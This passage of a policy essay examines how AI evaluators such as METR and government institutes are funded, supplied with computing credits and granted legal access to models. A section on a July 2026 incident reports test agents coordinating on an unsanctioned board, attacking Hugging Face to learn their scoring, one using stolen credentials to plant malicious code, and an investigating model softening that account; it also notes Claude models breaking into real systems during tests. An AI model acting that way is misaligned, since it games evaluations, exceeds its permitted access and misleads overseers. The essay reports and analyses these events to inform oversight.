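The UK's AI Security Institute has reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, enough for about eight teams of a dozen if they did nothing else. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute's testing and research, without giving the period it covers.

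The AI Security Institute does much of its testing itself. In one recent study, it compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute did not need a developer's invitation to test the open models. It has also run large experiments, published in *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people.

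The AI Security Institute also pays outsiders. Its Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security, including evaluation tools. The institute also supports a larger fund, the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its grants can reach £1 million, and its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each.

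Taxpayers provide only part of this money. According to a government announcement reposted by Granted AI, a website about grants, £5.6 million of the £27 million came from OpenAI, and Microsoft contributed too. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of a fund connected with an institute that tests its models. As with the AI Safety Fund, pooling the contributions keeps the conflict of interest modest. The conflict would be much more serious if the institute used the same money to pay for assessments of OpenAI's models.

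### The US institute

The American institute, CAISI, is much smaller. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The auditing institute AVERI plans for a cost of roughly $460,000 per staff member. At that rate, the American allocation would pay for about 22 people, fewer than two of the twelve-person teams.

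CAISI depends on developers' goodwill for access. Under President Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the new institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. President Trump has kept participation voluntary. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an executive order that asks developers to submit new models for review but does not compel them.

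In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News reported in September that the White House had not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore could not check which tests the companies had agreed to or what would happen if a model did badly.

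CAISI has also stopped publishing its own reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has started a separate programme. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the programme will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. Secret questions are useful for the same reason as FrontierMath's holdout set, but scoring models on set questions cannot replace having experts spend weeks trying to defeat a model's safeguards.

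### The European AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, pays outside organisations for some of its expertise. METR has a technical assistance contract to support the Office's methods for assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. METR does not say how much it is paid. The contract pays METR to help the Office decide how to test, not to report favourably or unfavourably on any one model.

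If the Office ever uses METR's methods to judge a model that METR has already assessed, it should ask another contractor to check the result.

The European Union also has a scientific panel that can issue warnings. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the panel began on 1 June 2026 with 60 independent experts. At least 80% must come from the EU or associated European countries, and no more than three may come from any one country. At least 48 members must therefore be European, from at least 16 countries, so a single government would have difficulty packing the panel with its supporters.

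The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and the alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members, or 20 people, can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. This separates the experts who give the warning from the officials who act on it. But experts who see only the public version of a model may not notice a danger until after the model is released.

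### Classified knowledge and public authority

A government's clearest reason to test models itself is that it knows things it cannot tell a contractor. Its weapons experts may know where past attempts to make a biological weapon failed, and can check whether a model solves those problems. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, private staff can sometimes get security clearance, but large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible with the most sensitive material. They also warn against exaggerating this advantage, because many biological tests, such as checking whether a model can help someone fix a failed experiment, need no secret information.

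Civil servants who test models also do not work for the developer, so they do not depend on it to keep their jobs or need to win its next contract.

Being part of government also gives an institute influence, even when the law gives it no power over a release. A developer that ignores a warning from the British government has to consider that the government might pass a law or stop buying the developer's products. The institute can also share its findings with other parts of government, so that hospitals or power companies have time to prepare for a new kind of attack.

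Officials who run some tests themselves also get better at judging tests run by others. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments carry out critical audits partly to build their own expertise. They point out that private firms, which learn most from inside access, may have no incentive to share what they learn. An institute that only bought reports would gradually get worse at telling whether a report was rigorous or just well written.

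### Pay, ministers and consent

Governments generally set pay by grade, while developers offer the same researchers very large salaries and shares. An official who wants to hire a leading biosecurity expert may need approval for the post, the salary and the security clearance before making an offer. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that bureaucratic inertia can slow the growth of specialist teams in new fields, and Stein and colleagues rate public bodies' resources as less flexible than those of private auditors.

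The British institute has nevertheless attracted leaders who have run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This is good evidence that public service can compete for talent, at least when the work is interesting and the institute is well funded. Such hiring also means that a public institute needs the same rules on shareholdings and recent jobs as a private evaluator, because its staff may have friends or former colleagues at the companies they test.

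Exposure to politics is a more serious problem. CAISI's new director was fired in April 2026, and the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST is now acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration planned a more formal arrangement, in which three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director.

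Critics worry that officials could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. Both could happen, since an office with easy access to the president may have more influence over policy but less freedom to publish bad news about it. No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a test result, but outsiders have little way to check on an institute that doesn't publish its findings or have a permanent head.

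The British institute is also close to ministers. The government's website lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, while the institute's own site calls it a directorate of the science department. Until September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) credits her with helping to build the institute's technical research and with work on economic growth, including the creation of AI Growth Zones, meant to attract investment in data centres.

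One person was therefore helping to run safety tests while also helping the government attract the industry being tested. This probably had benefits, because the prime minister could get technical advice from someone who understood the tests, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement. Leung has now left both full-time roles, so the government could easily give them to different people.

The British institute is close to ministers but has still given them unwelcome advice. On 30 November the prime minister's office published a letter to Andy Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The warning was frank, but it also suited Burnham,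 who was calling for an international agreement on AI. A finding that embarrassed the government would be a better test of the institute's independence.

A government could protect its institute's independence without cutting it off from ministers. A law could give the director a fixed term and require public reasons for dismissal. It could also set the budget for several years and require the institute to publish a summary of every completed test within, say, 60 days. Ministers could delay publishing the parts that would help an attacker, but they would have to disclose the delay.

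The remaining weakness is that an institute with no legal right to test needs the developer's consent. The developer can refuse access or provide a model too late, just as it can with METR, so the institute may soften a report to stay on good terms even though nobody there earns a fee. Refusing a government institute is riskier for the developer, because a government has other ways to apply pressure. But governments also want things from developers. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and will not test the companies' models, but the arrangement gives ministers another reason to avoid a quarrel with two developers whose models their institute examines.

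### The state as a client

Paying outside evaluators avoids some of these problems. An evaluator can hire at market rates, and several can work on the same question with different methods. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that public bodies could negotiate access to models on evaluators' behalf. This could help a small university team more than a larger grant would, because a developer that ignored the team's requests might respond to a government. They add that the state might take on evaluators' legal liability for a few years, so that the risk of a lawsuit would not deter new groups from starting.

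When a government institute pays outside evaluators, the state becomes their client, and they may fear losing public money as they would otherwise fear losing a developer's fees. A £200,000 grant would be about 2% of METR's 2025 revenue, so METR could risk annoying the official who awarded it. A university group that spends £500,000 a year might be much more careful not to annoy that official, because the same grant would be 40% of its budget.

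A government's preferences are also harder to predict than a developer's, because a minister may want reassuring results one year and alarming ones the next. If evaluators adjusted their findings to match, their results would be hard to compare over time.

Stein and colleagues are more optimistic about auditors whom a public body appoints. In their scheme, these auditors win repeat business by doing good work. This depends on officials rewarding accuracy. If officials can't judge accuracy, or if a minister reads the report before anyone decides whether to renew the auditor's contract, the auditor has reason to consider the minister's preferences when writing it.

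Three rules would help. Grants should guarantee the right to publish everything except dangerous details. A panel of scientists should decide on renewals, using back-checks where possible. And the institute should pay for work several years ahead, so that no report comes shortly before a funding decision. These rules would also make it harder to drop an evaluator that does poor work, so the contract would need to allow dismissal for missed deadlines or serious errors.

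### A biological test by both routes

Suppose a developer plans to release a model, and an institute wants to know whether the model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

If the institute uses its own staff, a team of perhaps a dozen, including biologists with security clearance, gets a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The team spends several weeks trying to get working instructions for making weapons from the model, then compares its answers with classified knowledge about what makes those weapons hard to produce. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend in-house development for tests like this because the tests require both secret information and deep access to the model. The institute can warn the developer before release, but the public may learn only whether the model passed, and no outsider can check the experts' judgement.

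An outside group paid by the institute might instead run a trial with novices. Half of them get the model and the internet, the others get only the internet, and all attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. The trial needs no classified information, and its results are easier to publish and repeat. It also measures what novices achieve, while the expert team has to guess how much its own skill contributed. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest funding several third parties to develop such studies.

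But a trial needs many people. Suppose 10% of novices would succeed without the model and 25% with it. The trial would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each participant cost £5,000, a figure invented for illustration, the trial would cost £1 million, the largest grant the Alignment Project offers.

A £200,000 grant, the Challenge Fund's maximum, would pay for only 20 people in each group, leaving a less than one in four chance of detecting the same difference. The researchers would most likely report no significant effect, and a developer or minister could use that result to reassure the public. Small grants could therefore make dangerous models look safe even if nobody softened a report. An institute that cannot afford a large enough trial should fund a different test or combine its money with another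 government's.

The trial would also take months, so it would probably finish after the model's release. It would be most useful to run the expert test before release and use the trial to check it. If the experts judged the model dangerous but the novices gained nothing from it, the novices might have failed to ask the right questions, or the experts might have underestimated how much practical skill the work requires. Evaluators could use either explanation to improve the next test.

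### Could a government replace private evaluators?

In its framework of June 2026, Anthropic asks governments to fund evaluators. Ideally, it would also like a government agency that can test models' abilities and judge the overall risk, given the likely threats and the developer's safeguards. It suggests that such an agency could eventually "supplement or even substitute for" independent evaluators.

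It is easy to support government testing that supplements the work of evaluators hired by developers. Replacing those evaluators completely also has some advantages. Developers could no longer pay their evaluators or look for lenient ones, and fewer organisations would handle dangerous versions of models. Aviation also relies heavily on public inspectors, and few passengers would prefer to let airlines choose their own inspectors.

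The main objection is that government institutes could become a "single point of failure" if their budgets shrank, as Thurnherr and colleagues warn. CAISI stopped publishing findings in 2026. If it had been the only body allowed to evaluate American models, the public would have received no new findings after that, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports would not have existed. An industry that disliked close scrutiny would also have had only one budget to lobby against, and a government can easily cut $10 million.

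A government monopoly on testing would also leave nobody to correct the tester's mistakes. A government tester can misjudge how to count a model's cheating just as a private one can, and secrecy makes its errors harder to find. Other governments' institutes could repeat some tests, but a developer might not want to send its unreleased models to several countries. Foreign governments may doubt a verdict from the country that profits most from the model's success.

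Combining testing with enforcement would also undermine one of the protections against government overreach suggested in Anthropic's framework. Under that protection, the enforcing agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The violations include a developer's failure to complete an evaluation and an independent evaluator's finding that the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. If the agency replaced the independent evaluator, it could make the finding that allowed it to act. The testers and the enforcers should therefore work for separate bodies, with different people appointing their heads.

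## Computing power and usage credits as a form of payment

Taxes, levies and donations can replace a developer's fees, but evaluators also need a lot of computing power, which developers often supply free. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, which it describes as "significant" and uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator whose programmers rely on a developer's model every day has more to lose from a dispute with that developer than one that uses the model only for tests.

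### Why testing an AI agent is expensive

Developers charge by the token, and output costs more than input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with input that the model has recently processed discounted to $0.20 per million. Answering an exam question may take a few thousand tokens. An AI agent works through dozens of steps and often rereads its earlier work at each one, so its bill grows quickly.

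According to *More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. If the evaluator sets a low token limit, the agent runs out on the longest tasks and looks less capable than it is. When AISI raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest task that the best models could reliably complete rose from about two hours to 14. A developer may therefore get a more reassuring report simply by giving the evaluator few credits.

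An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt, so tests have to be repeated, which multiplies the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a benchmark on which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight runs. It also reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on testing nine models on nine benchmarks. Running every test eight times would have cost about $320,000.

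Evaluators also pay for other models to grade the work. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. The runs cost about $8,000 with OpenAI's older o1 model, and grading them with a cheaper model added $1,320. Using o1 as the grader would have cost about $16,600, about twice as much as the runs.

Other published figures show how widely costs vary. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to look for flaws in benchmark tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explored ways to test agents on fewer tasks, and *EarlyEval* (2026) tried to save money by stopping runs once it could predict their outcome.

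| Work | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one benchmark task for flaws | $0.60 | *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* |
| Testing one agent on eight benchmarks | $800 (median) | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| One pass through a visual coding benchmark, with the costliest of three models | Over $2,200 | *EarlyEval* |
| One attempt at each of 75 machine-learning contests | $5,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
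| One agent on PaperBench, with grading | $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

Cheaper testing methods save the least on agent tests, which are the most expensive. Researchers have cut the cost of ranking models on fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200, but the best general method for agents cuts costs by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Stopping a run early is also riskier in a safety test than in a ranking, because the evaluator could miss an agent that seems to be failing but would break into the target network at step 90.

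### The $400,000 investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes METR's inquiry into what the agents did and why. The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate this used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

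GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The Next Web noted that the same company supplied the tool, funded the work and was its subject. Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

Besides giving the investigators credits, OpenAI raised the number of tokens they could process per minute from 40 million to 180 million and then to 400 million. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, lists GPT-5.6 Sol's September price as $4 per million input tokens. At that price, ignoring output and discounts for repeated text, $400,000 would buy 100 billion tokens. Processing them would have taken almost 42 hours at the original limit, but just over four hours at the final one. The first visit was meant to last only two days, so OpenAI could have narrowed the inquiry by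 quietly keeping the limit low, without cutting anything from the report.

OpenAI also switched off safeguards that had been blocking the investigators' analysis of hacking, which Wijk and colleagues call "crucial". A donor could have provided the $400,000 instead, but could not have switched off the safeguards.

The choice of model may have mattered more than the money. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarized the episode did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second GPT-5.6 Sol agent defended the omission, partly on the ground that other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators worried that such summaries were too charitable and said they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, though they had no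 specific evidence that it had. They also thought it might have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, an error that would not have favored OpenAI.

A model from another developer might have had different biases. But OpenAI's credits pay only for OpenAI's models, and sending confidential transcripts to a competitor would presumably have needed OpenAI's consent. As a compromise, an open-weight model running on computers the evaluator controls could reread a random tenth of the transcripts. At the same cost per transcript as GPT-5.6 Sol, this would add $40,000.

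METR's report discloses the value of the credits, the three speed limits and the errors the investigators caught in the AI's work. It also states that OpenAI set the dates under investigation, added one of the seven questions and could redact any non-public information. OpenAI's feedback led to changes in emphasis and tone. The investigators acknowledge that they considered whether a harsh process would discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls.

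There is little sign that the credits made the report gentler. Its findings were embarrassing, and the investigators used the credits to examine far more evidence. METR could also have paid the $400,000 itself. According to its *Updates*, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and the bill was less than 0.6% of that. The voluntary access was much harder to replace, and METR's stated concern about future invitations suggests that access mattered more to the investigators than the credits did.

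### Losing track of free usage

An evaluator may not know how much free usage it consumes. METR (2026) reported that in March thieves stole a key to its account for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because it was used to running very large evaluations and, since it wasn't paying, had "no natural token spend ceiling". It also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key at the time.

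This was mainly a security failure, but it also matters for independence. METR's website gives no dollar value for the free tokens it receives. To judge how much METR depends on each developer, readers need to know the yearly value of the tokens that developer provides, at the prices customers pay. METR could calculate this fairly easily, now that it monitors its usage more closely.

### What public computing power and money can buy

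Evaluators need computing power for several purposes, and a scheme that serves one may be useless for another.

| The evaluator wants to | Public computing power | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight models or its own analysis | Enough | Enough |
| Use a closed model that is on sale | No help | Enough, within the developer's terms and speed limits |
| Test an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards | No help | No help |

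A university or government can host an open-weight model on its own machines, but a closed model runs only on computers that the developer has approved. Evaluators with access to a public supercomputer therefore still need an account with the developer to test a closed model.

Evaluators cannot always buy access to a model, even when its price is published. Anthropic has listed Claude Mythos 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but with "limited availability". Security and biology researchers who want Anthropic's models with fewer safeguards must apply to a verification programme. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it could not have bought. Access to such models requires the developer's consent or a statutory right.

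### Public computing facilities

The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. It gives researchers computing time and other resources contributed by federal agencies and companies. American universities and non-profits can apply, as can some small firms with federal grants. At the launch, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. The full amount would have paid for two and a half investigations like METR's.

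In 2025, the UK AI Research Resource had two main machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with about 1,000 Intel chips. The government planned to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. The resource mainly serves academic researchers and small companies, but AISI has priority access, which makes this the clearest example of safety testing getting priority at a public computing facility.

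The European Union had selected 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. These centres are built around public supercomputers and offer free computing time, mainly to start-ups, small companies and researchers. They exist largely to help European firms build AI products, so an evaluator would have to compete for this time with companies that promise economic growth. California's CalCompute began as a plan for a public computing cluster. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, gave a consortium until 1 January 2027 to propose a design, but only if the legislature funded the work.

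Public facilities the size of Isambard-AI could easily support an evaluator's work on open-weight models. A project needing 200,000 chip-hours would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 37 hours. Timing is the greater difficulty, since applications for computing time can take months and METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. A public facility would help evaluators more if it reserved a small share of its time for them in advance. It would also need secure machines, because transcripts from a dangerous model should not be stored on a system that hundreds of research groups share.

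### Neutral credit pools, quotas and donor grants

A neutral body could hold developers' credits and distribute them to evaluators. Developers would deposit credits once a year and have no say in who used them. The administrator of a pooled fund could do this job.

Credits don't pool as well as cash. If one of five contributors withdraws from a cash fund, the fund can still use the other four's money to test that contributor's models. If OpenAI withdrew its credits, those from Anthropic and Google could not be used to test OpenAI's models. The body should therefore collect cash, buy usage at the normal price wherever a model is on sale, and keep donated credits as an extra.

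The agreement should also forbid developers from using records of evaluators' prompts and responses for anything except security. A developer that read an evaluator's prompts could learn the test questions and train its next model on them, even if the evaluator's name were hidden. Anthropic, for example, keeps prompts and responses from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some customers can avoid this.

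A law could instead require each developer to supply a fixed quota of usage, which would stop a developer from cutting off a critic. If the quota were a dollar amount, however, a developer could reduce its real contribution by raising its prices. A quota in tokens avoids this but could become too small as agents take on longer tasks. *Proof of Time* (2026) found that raising the number of messages an agent could exchange from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally. The law should therefore set the quota in tokens, have a public body review it each year, and require a minimum speed. The quota should also cover the most capable model on sale, so that a developer cannot meet its duty with an old one.

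Donors can pay for computing power directly. Epoch AI received $600,000 from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for a "compute budget". Cash is more flexible than credits because it can pay for any developer's models, but the evaluator then depends on the donor to renew the grant. Epoch AI already gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving, so the grant slightly increased its dependence on that donor while removing its dependence on developers for credits.

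### A yearly budget for one evaluator

Suppose an evaluator tests eight closed models a year, two from each of four developers, all at the prices of Claude Fable 5.2. For each model, it runs 100 tasks with 50 million tokens each and ten week-long tasks with a billion tokens each, and repeats everything eight times. Suppose also that 90% of the tokens are text the model rereads at the discounted price, 8% are new input and 2% are output. A run of 50 million tokens then costs:

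**45 × $0.20 + 4 × $8 + 1 × $40 = $81**

A billion-token run costs 20 times as much, or $1,620. Testing one model therefore costs 800 × $81 + 80 × $1,620 = $194,400.

Another model then reads all the new input and output once, at GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $4 per million tokens. This costs $48,000 for each model tested, excluding the cost of the reading model's own output. The evaluator also investigates one incident, at the same cost as METR's investigation, and rents 200,000 chip-hours at $2.50 an hour for its work on open-weight models.

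| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Running tests on eight closed models | $1.56 million |
| Reading the transcripts | $0.38 million |
| One incident investigation | $0.40 million |
| Renting chips for open-weight models | $0.50 million |
| Total | $2.84 million |

The task numbers and token mix are invented, and different choices could easily double or halve the total. The total is more than a third of everything METR spent in 2025. The next table shows how much of that total each arrangement would cover, assuming the neutral pool is large enough to meet the evaluator's needs.

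| Arrangement | Covers | Evaluator must still find |
|---|---|---|
| Free credits from each developer | $2.34 million | $0.50 million |
| Public computing power | $0.50 million | $2.34 million |
| Neutral credit pool | $2.34 million | $0.50 million |
| Legal quota of $600,000 from each developer | $2.05 million | $0.78 million |
| Donor grant the size of Epoch AI's | $0.60 million | $2.24 million |

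Public computing power covers less than a fifth of the budget, because most of the cost comes from closed models. The quota works well in a year without an investigation, when each developer must supply about $485,000 of usage. But an investigation adds $400,000 to one developer's share, and the evaluator cannot use another developer's spare quota to cover it. The law should therefore require extra usage after a serious incident, when a developer may be least willing to offer it.

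A neutral pool covers as much of an evaluator's budget as developers' gifts do today, and it leaves the evaluator more independent. Together, the pool and public computing power would cover the whole budget.

Evaluators can reduce their dependence on developers before any new institution exists. METR could now afford to pay the normal price for models on sale and accept free usage only for versions that nobody can buy. A small university team probably could not, so a neutral pool should serve such teams first.

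## Legal rights of access and the protection of secrets

An evaluator that gets its fees from a pooled fund and its computing power from a neutral supplier can still lose access to the next model if it needs the developer's permission to see it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges, who quotes the comparison, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That would be true whoever paid METR. A bank cannot send a supervisor away for writing a harsh report, because the supervisor's right to be there comes from the law.

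A statutory access right would let an AI evaluator examine a model or records, or question staff, without the developer's consent. The right would be of little use if it covered only what any customer can see, or if the evaluator could not publish what it learned.

### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, evaluators can inspect and change the model's internal calculations. The paper treats information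 about the model and time for testing separately from these levels.

| Access | What the evaluator may find | Main risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Failures of the product that customers use | Bad publicity |
| Unreleased version without safeguards | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Misuse by the evaluator or a thief |
| Internals | Abilities and hidden behaviour that prompting misses | Reverse engineering of the model |
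| Records and staff | Whether the developer's claims about its testing and monitoring are true | Loss of trade secrets |

Access to a version of the model without safeguards is still black-box access, because the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. It is much better than the public interface, where safeguards interfere with testing and usage limits can prevent evaluators from running enough tests.

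Access to internals helps most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator that can only collect answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. One that can read the token probabilities can calculate the answer's likelihood directly, provided it knows which answer to look for. Further training can also bring out abilities that the model has learned but does not normally show.

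Testing a model cannot establish whether a company kept proper records of the model's past behavior. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR did not discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic might have overlooked it for much longer if the company had not had to hand over its records.

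Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. If an access right set no minimum period, a developer could comply by opening the model for two days.

### The European Commission's power to test

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body a right of access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents provided are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying with the law. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a qualified alert from the EU's scientific panel. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, and can ask for source code.

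The Commission may appoint experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. They must be independent of AI developers, so the Commission would have to decide whether an evaluator that accepts free credits from a developer qualifies. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million.

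An expert appointed in this way would not need to please the developer, who could neither choose nor dismiss them. But the power is only investigative, so the Commission has no duty to test every model before release. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that this exemption covers a model it is still testing or uses only inside the company. OpenAI was testing its models internally when they attacked Hugging Face, so the EU's right of access may be weakest in the kind of case that most worries evaluators.

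### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers more routine testing. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests.

Under the Code, a developer may skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

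Both exceptions are reasonable for a young field, but a developer could abuse them. The developer is the first to judge whether its new model is as safe as the old one. It could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered too little money or demanded too much control over the report. A public list of qualified evaluators, which any assignment scheme would need, would make it much harder for a developer to claim that nobody was available.

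The Code requires "appropriate" access without defining it precisely, though it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had half that time with Claude Mythos 5.1. Charnock and colleagues try to define appropriate access more precisely with three levels, each combining a type of access with an amount of information. They suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a significant jump in ability might call for grey-box access and substantial information. They would consider white-box access and comprehensive information when a release decision depends on the evaluation. This scale is sensible, but nobody knows for certain how large a jump is until someone has tested the model, so an evaluator should be able to ask for the next level if its first results are worrying.

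### Safe harbours for researchers

People who test released models without an invitation need a different kind of protection. A researcher who tries to defeat a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of use, lose their account or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects researchers from these consequences if they act in good faith.

The Code of Practice gives independent evaluators limited access and legal protection. After a release, signatories agree to give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's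 procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

That time limit is valuable because it gives the developer about six weeks to fix a problem without letting it suppress the finding. But the developer chooses which evaluators get this access, using criteria it publishes itself. A general safe harbour would protect anyone who followed the same rules, including critics the developer would never choose.

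The United States gives researchers partial legal protection. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal law against computer crime. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and many tests of an AI model, such as whether it will help plan a poisoning, are not security research in the usual sense. A wider safe harbour would cost the government very little, but it would not help anyone test an unreleased model.

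### Access under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would go further than the Code by making access compulsory for evaluators that a developer hires. Under the US House of Representatives text, the third party that audits a developer's compliance must get timely access to all the materials, records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. A licensed IVO would have the same right on request. A very large developer that refused an IVO access could owe up to $1 million for each day of delay.

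The evaluator has these rights only while the developer employs it. A developer that replaced its IVO after a harsh report would end that IVO's right to see the next model. The right of access would improve the evidence behind each assessment but do little to reduce the IVO's fear of losing access. If a public body assigned the IVO instead, the same provision in the bill would protect an IVO that criticized the developer.

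| Legal route | Who holds the right | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, and experts it appoints | Access to models outside the Act's scope |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators that the developer accepts | Whether to sign, and whom to accept |
| FRONTIER Act | An auditor or licensed IVO that the developer hires | Whom to hire, and some security rules |
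| General safe harbour | Any researcher who follows the rules | Everything beyond the public product |

### Trade secrets, weights and dangerous findings

When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, it wrote that it does not publish everything its evaluators see because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Both reasons are sound, but the two kinds of information need different protection.

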